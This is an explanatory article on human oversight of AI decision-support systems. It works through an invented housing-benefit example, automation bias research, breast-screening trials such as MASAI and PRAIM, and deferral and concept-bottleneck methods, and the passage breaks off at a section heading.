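# Human oversight of AI decision support: dividing decisions, human review, responsibility and written limits

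## How software and people share a decision

A decision-support system is software that informs, scores, ranks or recommends, while a person formally decides. Hospitals use such systems to mark suspect regions on scans, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and public offices use them to process benefit claims. The person's role is called human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when its workings, outputs or setting create a risk. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

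A reviewer, the person to whom the software passes all or part of a case, may have the formal power to decide but little real control. They may see only a score, or have half a minute for each file. Reviewers have real control when they can see what matters, have the time and skill to judge it, can change the outcome, and do so when the software is wrong.

### An invented housing-benefit claim

Suppose a city council pays part of the rent for people on low incomes, and a tenant applies. She works irregular warehouse shifts and rents her flat from her uncle. A basic decision-support system would read her documents and show a caseworker one line, "refuse", with buttons to agree or disagree. Four design measures could change this arrangement.

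The council could start by dividing the decision. Decision decomposition means splitting one decision into smaller judgements, called factors, that different people or programs can settle. Here the factors are the claimant's identity, her income, her rent, who else lives in the flat, and whether the tenancy is genuine, meaning that the uncle really expects her to pay the rent. Payroll records will nearly always settle her income, but no document can fully establish whether the tenancy is genuine. A single overall score would not show the caseworker which of the five factors had caused the claim to fail.

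Once a decision is divided into factors, the software can return some of them to a person under a rule called a deferral. The crudest kind is a confidence threshold. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a more careful kind that uses conformal prediction. For a case x, the software produces a set of possible answers C(x) that contains the true answer y with at least a chosen probability: P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α. If the set holds one answer, the software settles the factor. If "genuine" and "not genuine" both remain, the caseworker chooses. On certain tasks, people and software together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the set. The guarantee is an average over many cases, so a set with a single answer can still be wrong, and no person checks it.

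The third measure is a record of who settled each factor, on what evidence and for what reason. It serves accountability, which requires an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. A sign-off records much less, because it is a person's formal approval of an outcome whether or not that person examined it. When Gaube and colleagues tried out a template for documenting oversight on a hiring system, writing down the roles revealed a risk that it would be unclear which of two designated overseers was responsible. Keeping records also changes how reviewers behave, sometimes for the worse. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report each time they override the software's recommendation may stop overriding it when they expect to have no good explanation. The council could ask for a reason whether reviewers accept or override the recommendation,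 though this would mean more typing.

Finally, a specification is a written, machine-checkable statement of what the software may, must or must not do. The council might write that the software may approve a claim on its own if documents settle every factor and the award is under £900 a month, and that it must never refuse, reduce or stop a payment on its own. A separate program checks each proposed action against these rules before it takes effect. The warehouse worker's claim does not meet the first rule because the tenancy question is still unsettled, so it waits for the caseworker. The program can check only rules written in precise terms, such as "under £900", and not general instructions such as "treat claimants fairly".

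### Four stages at which software can take over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four kinds of function that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate different functions to different degrees. These distinctions help to locate the software's influence on a decision.

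In the housing office, the software might fetch payroll data and bank statements (acquisition), average the claimant's income and compare her rent with the local market (analysis), recommend refusal (selection), and send the letter (implementation). If the council automates every stage except selection, an official makes the decision using evidence that the software gathered and condensed. Suppose the program averaged twelve weeks of shifts and the warehouse cut the claimant's hours last week. The income on the screen is out of date, but the recommendation based on it looks sound, so the error made during analysis is almost invisible to the official at selection.

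Parasuraman and colleagues want designers to judge a choice of levels of automation first by its effect on human performance, and only then by factors such as how reliable the automation is and how serious its consequences are. They put human performance first because automation doesn't only replace some of people's work, but also changes what they do and can add new coordination work.

### Three kinds of human in the loop

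Software that gets input from a person while it runs is usually called "human in the loop", a phrase that covers very different arrangements. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish these arrangements using the oracle machine, a concept from computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute. An oracle machine is a program that at certain points submits a question to an outside source, called the oracle and in this paper a person, and continues once it receives an answer.

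The rest of the analysis depends on what they call a real query. A question to the person is a real query if the computation forks at that point and the branches do not all lead to the same set of possible outputs. A program that asks for the caseworker's opinion and then prints "refuse" regardless has made no real query. The person may also have an emergency stop, which halts the program with no output. Stopping does not count as an output.

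| Set-up | Real queries | Formal counterpart | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Total function | The caseworker can let the refusal go out or halt it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the very end | Many-one reduction | The caseworker reads the finished analysis and picks the outcome |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | Turing reduction | The caseworker settles the tenancy, the software recalculates and asks about a second adult in the flat, and so on |

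Trivial monitoring leaves the person passive, so fatigue, misplaced trust or lack of courage can defeat it. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes. Its software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, then spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her, including as a vehicle and a bicycle. It warned the employee at the wheel 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about human reaction time. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. Whether this was trivial monitoring is debatable, since a driver who brakes in time changes where the car ends up, but the timings still show how monitoring by a passive person can fail. Criminal and civil liability both fell on the employee, an example of what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a "moral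 crumple zone", in which the human absorbs the blame and the machine's makers are shielded.

In an endpoint action, an unclear screen, a late notification or a bias in the reviewer's judgement directly affects the result because there is no later check. The review can also become less effective over time. If the caseworker accepts whatever the software suggests, she is still being asked a real question but only repeats the software's answer.

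Extended interaction between a person and the software spreads risk over many exchanges but also adds new risks. Roles get confused, small biases add up over many answers, people tire, and the software may adapt to its user in ways nobody intended. A long exchange can also seem substantial even when many small answers have barely changed the output.

Chiodo and colleagues nevertheless favour involved interaction because it lets a given person help solve the most problems and because each question reveals something about what the program is doing. Their argument is about what the set-up makes possible in theory, and it leaves open how tired caseworkers will perform. One of their remarks also bears on decomposition. Formally, 20 yes-or-no questions put to a person can be replaced by one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options, although in practice a person can manage only the questions.

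They also see an unavoidable trade-off. More questions make the process easier to explain, but they make it harder to hold anyone responsible for it, because the human and machine contributions are harder to separate. This seems right where the program between the questions is opaque. It seems weaker for the housing claim, where the council could rerun the calculation with one answer changed and see whether the result changes.

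### Automation bias and lost practice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and also when they held a more favourable view of AI. The effort required depends partly on interface design. Reviewers will make fewer corrections if they have to fill in a form to disagree but can agree with one click.

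Poor human review has better explanations than laziness. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere when a system is reliable, and that a long period without bad consequences can make them careless. A recommendation also anchors the reviewer's judgment, so a judge who has seen a high risk score will tend to notice the facts that fit it. One remedy is to have reviewers reach their own view before they see the recommendation. Another is to make them think about the case for a while before they finish, which partly counters anchoring but makes the system less popular with its users.

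If reviewers record their own answer before seeing the software's, the bias can also be measured. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on software that helps pathologists, adopts a measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012, which counts the cases in which a person was right at first and then switched to the software's wrong answer. In the housing office, this would be a caseworker who correctly enters "genuine", sees "not genuine" on the screen and changes her answer. This measure isolates the bias better than counting every wrong output that reviewers accept, because some of those reviewers would have made a mistake without the software. It is still unclear whether time pressure makes the bias worse, and the findings differ between tasks.

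Even with good intentions and a good interface, automation can leave operators without the skills they need. In *Ironies of Automation*, which deals with industrial plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than average. But skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator may no longer have it after years of watching a screen.

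Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. She calls this "an impossible task". Perhaps the final irony, she concludes, is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

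The point about practice applies well to office work, but the one about seconds and minutes applies less well, since a caseworker can take a day over a file. If the software settles every routine claim and defers only odd tenancies, a caseworker hired this year will never see the ordinary cases that would help them recognise an odd one. The first cohort will cope because they learned the work by hand. Bainbridge saw the same thing in plants whose automation was "riding on" the skills of former manual operators. Her remedies were a spell of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. The council could similarly send some routine claims to caseworkers, though this would give up part of the saving.

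### What a reviewer needs

In the summer of 2025, a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, discussed what makes oversight effective. Its report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists four conditions: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues had worked out these conditions in detail a year earlier, starting from the view that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk.

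Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would prevent the harm. The caseworker must be able to find out that the warehouse cut the claimant's hours, but she need not know how the software weighs a payslip. Causal power means her action can change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an office where nobody acts on her objections.

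Self-control, the least obvious of the four, means that a person can decide on any available course of action and follow through. Exhaustion undermines it, and so can dull work. If overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind must wander, the oversight fails however conscientious the person is. Fitting intentions means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to everyone's interests. Malice is the extreme failure of this condition, but a conflict of roles is probably more common, as when a recruiter has to fill posts with the strongest candidates and also guard against unfairness, or when a caseworker has a target of sixty files a day.

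On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Being recorded as the decision-maker therefore does not make someone morally responsible. If the screen hid the relevant payslip from a caseworker, she was not morally responsible for refusing the claim, even if the council's log names her as the person who refused it.

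Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different amounts of knowledge and power. As a result, two honest auditors could disagree about whether an office passes. Gaube and colleagues set a test that is easier to state: whether oversight makes harms less likely and less severe. Their most demanding standard is synergy, in which person and software together do better than either alone. Testing for synergy requires data on outcomes, and the figure an office can get most easily is a bad substitute.

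### Why agreement rates do not measure control

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer accepts the software's recommendation. A high rate does not by itself prove that the software is good, as some people believe, or that the reviewer is rubber-stamping, as others do. Suppose the software handles 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong, and a reviewer overrides it 30 times. Ten of those overrides correct errors, and 20 change correct results to wrong ones.

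| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 930 | 20 | 950 |
| Software wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The reviewer agrees with the software in 97% of cases. She lets through 40 of its errors and introduces 20 of her own, so the council makes 60 mistakes instead of the 50 it would have made without a reviewer.

In general, let N be the number of cases, E the software's errors, c the errors that the reviewer corrects and s the correct results that she spoils. Then:

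- agreement rate = 1 − (c + s)/N
- final errors = E − c + s

The agreement rate depends on the sum of c and s, while the change in errors depends on the difference between them. With 30 overrides, the agreement rate is always 97%, but the number of final errors can range from 20, if every override is a correction, to 80, if every override is a mistake. A reviewer who corrected all 50 errors and introduced none would agree in 95% of cases, less often than a reviewer who made 30 mistaken overrides.

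The reviewer in the example wrongly overrides only 20 of 950 correct results, about 2.1%. But correct results outnumber errors by 19 to 1, so at that rate she would have to catch 40% of the software's errors to fix as many results as she spoils, and she catches 20%. Fixing as many as she spoils becomes harder as the software improves. With 10 errors in 1,000 claims, she would spoil about 21 correct results at the same 2.1% rate, more than the total number of errors.

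Counting all errors equally can mislead in the other direction, so the comparison should also account for severity. If the ten corrected errors were wrongful refusals that would have made people lose their homes, and the 20 spoiled results were overpayments of a few pounds, the council might reasonably prefer 60 errors to 50.

Langer and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, the system's performance with and without oversight. To do this, the council needs to know the right answer in a sample of claims. The sample needs to include claims where the caseworker agreed with the software, because all 40 missed errors are among those. The council could have experienced caseworkers decide the sampled claims without seeing the recommendations. This is slow and costly, whereas the software provides the agreement rate at no extra cost.

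## Breast cancer screening: software decides how many radiologists look

The housing office would have to pay for extra checks to learn how many errors its reviewers let through. In breast cancer screening, ordinary medical follow-up provides part of this information, because some of the cancers that radiologists miss are found before the next screening. Researchers can therefore judge a way of dividing the work between people and software by its results, and two recent studies have done so with several hundred thousand women.

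### Double reading

In most organised European screening programmes, two radiologists independently examine every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes the Norwegian version. Each radiologist scores each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If either gives a score of 2 or more, two or three radiologists hold a consensus meeting to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to a consensus meeting. The programme recalled 3.2% of women and found cancer in 0.63%.

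The second reader catches cancers that the first overlooks. But nearly all the scans are normal and breast radiologists are scarce, so the second reading is an obvious place to save work.

### How the Swedish trial assigned readers

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is a randomised trial at four sites in south-western Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary double reading or reading supported by a program called Transpara. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

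The software gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For examinations scored 8 or higher, the software also marks suspicious areas on the image and scores each one.

| Score | Radiologists | Marks on the image | Special instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | None | None |
| 8–9 | One | Hidden until the end of the reading | None |
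| 10 | Two | Hidden until the end of the reading | None |
| 10, riskiest 1% | Two | Hidden until the end of the reading | Recall unless the finding is an obvious false positive |

Radiologists could see the software's risk score from the start, both in their case list and beside the image. They were instructed to turn on the marks showing where the software had found something only after they had read the scan.

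The researchers wanted the score to influence the readers and called this a "beneficial bias". Radiologists who know that cancer is more common among high-scoring scans should miss fewer cancers there and raise fewer false alarms among low-scoring scans, where cancer is rare. The worry is that they will also miss more cancers in the low-scoring group. The Harvard vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that such misses become more frequent as a disease becomes rarer.

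Only radiologists could recall a woman. The radiologist reading a scan could clear it, recall the woman, or refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. The software put 655 examinations in its riskiest group, and despite the instruction, radiologists recalled the woman in only 38.9% of them.

They had no such say over how many people read each scan, because the software's allocation took effect automatically. About 92% of the examinations in the software's group went to a single radiologist, who could ask for a consensus meeting but had little reason to if the scan looked normal. When the software failed to produce a score, the scan received ordinary double reading.

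### What happened to the women

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The table combines these results with the earlier counts from Hernström and colleagues and covers the 105,915 women in the analysis.

| | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
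| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. The radiologist may have missed it, or it may have grown since the screening. The main question was whether having only one radiologist read most scans would lead to more interval cancers.

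The researchers used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, here 20%. The interval cancer rate with software was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because the upper end of the interval was just below the limit of 1.20, the trial gives good evidence against an increase of 20% or more, but it does not establish a decrease. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

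Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found:

- with software: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- double reading: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly did not recall, was the same in both groups, so the radiologists found the extra cancers without many more false alarms (772 against 765).

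The gain in sensitivity may partly reflect overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. Screening with software found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but the totals were 420 with software and 355 without. Apart from chance, the difference must consist of cancers that would otherwise have surfaced later or never. Early treatment may help women whose cancers would have surfaced later, but the others get treatment they did not need. The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and that there was no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and would have added to overdiagnosis.

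The 44% cut in workload refers to the number of readings, not hours. Hovda and colleagues estimate that reading screening mammograms takes up only 9% of radiologists' work at Norwegian breast centres, so halving it would free about 4.5% of their time. They calculate that a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would use up more time than that. In MASAI, the recall rate rose only from 1.9% to 2.1%.

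### The German safety net

In PRAIM, a study within Germany's national screening programme, two radiologists still read every scan, but software influenced how they read. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites, whose scans were read by 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023.

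The software, Vara MG, labelled about 57% of scans "normal" in the radiologists' list of cases. It also had a "safety net" for the roughly 1.5% of scans that it rated highly suspicious. The radiologist first read such a scan without seeing the software's rating. If she passed it as clear, the software showed an alert and outlined the suspicious region, and she had to decide whether to change her assessment.

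In the software group of 260,739 women, 3,959 scans met the threshold for an alert. Radiologists saw only 2,233 alerts, because they had already found the other scans suspicious. They accepted 1,077 alerts (48%) and rejected the rest. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of the cancers found in that group. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That is true only if the other radiologist would have missed them too.

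Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans that the software had labeled "normal". It is unknown whether they were right to reject 1,156 alerts. Some rejections will have spared women needless tests, but others may have left a cancer undetected. The researchers expected to need two to three years of follow-up to tell which.

PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI about detection because women were not randomly assigned to groups. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software's viewer, and a scan counted as software-supported if at least one of its two readers used it. They could see the "normal" label before choosing. Some read all the "normal" scans in the new viewer and then used their old one for the rest, partly because the old one had a better zoom function and made consensus meetings easier. As a result, the control group had a higher proportion of suspicious scans than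 the software-supported group.

The researchers had to change their analysis plan, giving most weight to the kinds of scans and pairs of readers that appeared in both groups. After this correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 against 38.3. Before it, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0 cancers, and recalls were clearly higher with the software (44.5 against 38.4). The correction seems sound, and when the researchers applied it to a placebo comparison they found almost no effect, as they should have. But the size of the benefit depends on the correction, and some of the researchers work for Vara, which sells the software. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be chance.

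### Radiologists who followed wrong ratings

These results may seem to conflict with a well-known 2023 laboratory experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

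| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is a large effect. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, yet even they gave the wrong rating more than half the time. But the experiment did not test any real software, and 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. Choosing the wrong category is also a much broader kind of error than missing a cancer. And because the experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, it doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 scans with no suggestion.

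In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British screening programme examine 60 cases unaided and, six weeks later, with commercial software. On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these scans, so the absence of a mark seems to have made them search less.

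On 14 healthy cases with false marks, though, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives an example. Six of the ten readers would have recalled a healthy woman when working unaided, but only two did when the software marked her scan with scores of 35 and 10 out of 100. Perhaps they took the low scores as reassurance, in which case automation bias helped them.

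The evidence is less clear on whether radiologists are less easily misled by the software if they read the images before seeing its rating. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly shifted 30% of the software's ratings by one category. When radiologists saw the software's rating first, automation bias occurred in 36.1% of the altered cases. When they saw it only after their own reading, they wrongly revised their answer in 33.9%. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they give little support to the idea that reading first is enough to prevent automation bias.

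### Why biased readers can still do better with software

Automation bias causes harm only when the software is wrong, and in screening its errors are rarer than in these experiments. Let q be the share of cancers that the software marks, g the rise in the readers' sensitivity on those cancers, and l the fall on the cancers it fails to mark. Then:

change in sensitivity = q × g − (1 − q) × l

Suppose the software marks 90 of 100 cancers, and readers' detection of unmarked cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as in the British experiment. The readers would miss about three more of the ten unmarked cancers, so they would find more cancers overall if the marks helped them find four more among the other 90. In the experiment, the software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. At that rate, the same bias would make readers miss 11 more cancers in every 100, and the marks would have to help them find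 12 more among the remaining 65. The software could therefore help readers in a clinic, where it misses fewer cancers, even if it made the same readers do worse in the laboratory.

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, software replaced one of the two readers for nearly 55,000 women. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, cancer detection was 4% higher than with two radiologists. But the researchers were concerned that the radiologists agreed too often with the software's wrong flags and too rarely with its correct ones.

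The risk of deferring to the software also depends on what it suggests. PRAIM's alert appears only after a radiologist has passed a scan as clear, so accepting it too readily may cause a needless recall but cannot cause a missed cancer. A consensus meeting then filters out many of the false alarms. Trusting the "normal" label too readily could lead a radiologist to miss a cancer. Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds over scans with that label and 30 seconds over scans with neither a label nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the label may exploit automation bias to reduce needless recalls. In MASAI, the danger is greatest for a cancer with a low score, because only one radiologist reads the scan, the software marks nothing on it, and the score suggests that all is well. The interval cancer result limits how much harm this can have done overall, but some women may still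 have been harmed while more benefited.

### Triage, marks and skill

In MASAI's software group, the software triaged every woman's scans and added marks to those that scored high enough. The trial therefore cannot separate the effects of triage, marks and showing readers the score. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies by type of workflow. Triage left detection about the same (a ratio of 1.02 to conventional reading) and reduced recalls by 11%. Marks alone were associated with 31% more detected cancers, but this rests on two studies, and the confidence interval runs from a 10% fall to a 91% rise. I would not credit marks with MASAI's extra detected cancers on this basis, especially as most of the pooled studies simulated the workflow on old scans. A trial that varied triage, marks and visible scores separately could measure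 the effect of each.

Neither study lasted long enough to measure how radiologists' skill changes. In MASAI, 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screen reading. They also rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so they worked without the software in about half their sessions. This resembles the regular hands-on practice that Bainbridge recommended, which radiologists would lose in a clinic that used the software for every scan. Hernström and colleagues suggest that detection improved during the trial partly because radiologists came to trust the software more. Greater trust helps when the software is right, but it could also make radiologists less likely to notice cancers the software misses.

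### Who answers for a missed cancer

Suppose the manufacturer's software gives a scan a score of 6, one radiologist clears it, and a year later the woman finds a lump that was visible on the scan. Under double reading, two radiologists would have examined the scan. Only one did because the clinic had adopted a rule that scans scoring below 10 get one reader, and the software scored this scan below 10.

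*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a program on past Norwegian scans. Version 1.7, the version number used in MASAI, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Both gave a 10 to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. For some women, a second reading would have depended on which version the clinic had installed.

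The radiologist is the easiest person to blame, since hers is the only human judgement on that scan. She is answerable for how carefully she read it, but she did not choose to read it without a second radiologist. Responsibility for that choice belongs more naturally with whoever approved the cut-off and the software version, and a clinic could record their names in advance. The trials measured the workflow's performance and did not settle how to divide liability. Eisemann and colleagues call for the legal implications to be assessed before software replaces human double reading.

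Hovda and colleagues note that the AI Act's requirement of human oversight still needs a working definition, and that this definition might eventually allow software alone to read low-risk scans. Eisemann and colleagues modelled a version of PRAIM in which radiologists did not read any scan the software labelled "normal". Radiologists' readings fell by 56.7% and detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, but that round of screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists had found in the scans labelled "normal".

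## Peer review in ten parts: choosing what people must judge

The Swedish screening software passed each entire scan to one or two radiologists. Software can also pass on part of a case, so that a person judges only the factors on which their view adds something. Researchers have tested a rule for choosing those factors in peer review, where other researchers assess a paper before a conference or journal accepts it.

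### Deferring whole cases

The simplest deferral rule passes a case to a person whenever the software's confidence is low, regardless of how good the person is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of software that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at it, the software should answer despite its low confidence. Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the software on past decisions to reduce the combined errors of the software and the person.

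Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the rule that produces the fewest errors. Let p be the probability that the software's best answer is right in a given case, and q the probability that the expert is right. The software should defer when q ≥ p. It should answer if p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, even though it will be wrong in three such cases out of ten, and defer if p = 0.9 and q = 0.95. A designer can also subtract a penalty from q for the expert's time.

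Estimating q requires records of how experts decided similar cases. Madras and colleagues had none, so they trained other programs to simulate the decision-makers and gave them facts that the deferring program lacked. For criminal defendants, the extra fact was whether the person had later committed a violent offence, which revealed the right answer for some of them. Even when the simulated judge was unreliable about younger defendants, the deferring program and the judge did better together than either did alone. This shows that the method can use a person's strengths once they are known, but it provides little evidence about real judges.

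The rule also assumes that people are equally accurate whichever cases they receive. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Too Much of the Same*. They tried three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. The methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class when the target was to defer 10% of all cases. The researchers then had 226 people sort galaxy images into smooth and not smooth. People who received a lopsided mix were less accurate on the more common kind, perhaps because a long run of the same answer made them doubt it. A hospital that measured its doctors' accuracy on ordinary cases could therefore overestimate how well they would handle deferred ones.

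Handing over a whole case can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a small example in which the software has one fact and the expert has another, and each alone is right half the time. No deferral rule can improve on that, because whichever one decides lacks the other's fact. Asking the expert for their fact and combining it with the software's gives better answers.

### Correcting one part of a prediction

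Concept bottleneck models let people supply single facts in this way. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide a prediction into two stages. The first stage, g, turns an input x into values for a list of factors that people have named in advance, which they call concepts. The second stage, f, predicts the outcome from those values alone:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

For knee X-rays, the software estimates ten factors, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and uses them to predict an arthritis grade from 0 to 3. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that value, and the software recalculates the grade.

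Correcting two of the ten factors cut the typical error (root mean square) from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But the researchers copied the correct values from their dataset, so the result applies to a radiologist who never enters a wrong value.

Corrections help only if the second stage uses each value as its label suggests. In one version, Koh and colleagues trained both stages together with too little weight on getting the factors right, and entering the correct values slightly increased the error. A related problem is concept leakage, in which the factor values also carry hidden information about the outcome, so a reviewer who changes the value labelled "bone spur" may be changing something else as well. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) mentions two proposed remedies: training the stages separately and allowing only yes-or-no values.

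Few researchers have tested whether real people benefit. Bogani, Debole and colleagues did so with 705 people and two tasks in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). In one task, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the software was correct on 80% of the emails it helped with.

| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the email | 76% |
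| The software's verdict | 81% |
| The verdict and six factors | 83% |
| The verdict and six factors that they could change | 83% |

The differences between the three groups with software could easily be due to chance. On emails the software got wrong, however, people who saw the factors but could not change them were right 68% of the time, against 55% for people who saw only the verdict. The statistical evidence for this difference is borderline (p = 0.047), but these are the cases where oversight matters most. Across both tasks, the benefits appeared only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the factors, and used the controls.

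People use the controls for more than correcting mistakes. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), only about half of experts' changes corrected an error, and the experts made fewer changes as the study went on. They may have needed fewer because they had learned how the software behaved, but the study could not entirely rule out a loss of interest.

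### Choosing which factors to ask about

A radiologist could check all ten knee factors, but Koh and colleagues also built a bird identification model that used 112. With that many, the software needs a rule for choosing which ones a person should check.

Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, give each factor a score:

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

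Uncertainty is how unsure the software is of the factor's value, and influence is how much the prediction should change once that value is known. The weights α, β and γ are tuned on past cases. The software asks about the factor with the highest score, updates its prediction and repeats. With five questions, this improved accuracy by 5–10% over competing methods. One weakness is that a very uncertain factor can score well even if its value would not affect the outcome, because the score is a sum.

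Chauhan and colleagues also assume that the person always answers correctly. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, drop that assumption and use learning to defer for each factor separately. They simulated people who were right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. In one test on synthetic data, the software deferred everything when the penalty for asking was very low, so a designer who wants to save people's time has to set the penalty carefully.

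Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, set a fixed budget instead, meaning the largest number of factors that people may judge in each case. Their method uses three kinds of data:

- A, the AI's scores for every factor, which are cheap and always available
- H, human scores for the same factors, which are costly and which the method treats as correct
- Y, the outcome to predict, which in peer review is the average overall score from a paper's reviewers

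The aim is to choose the factors whose human scores, added to all the AI scores, give the most accurate prediction of Y.

### Why relevance is multiplied by what the AI cannot predict

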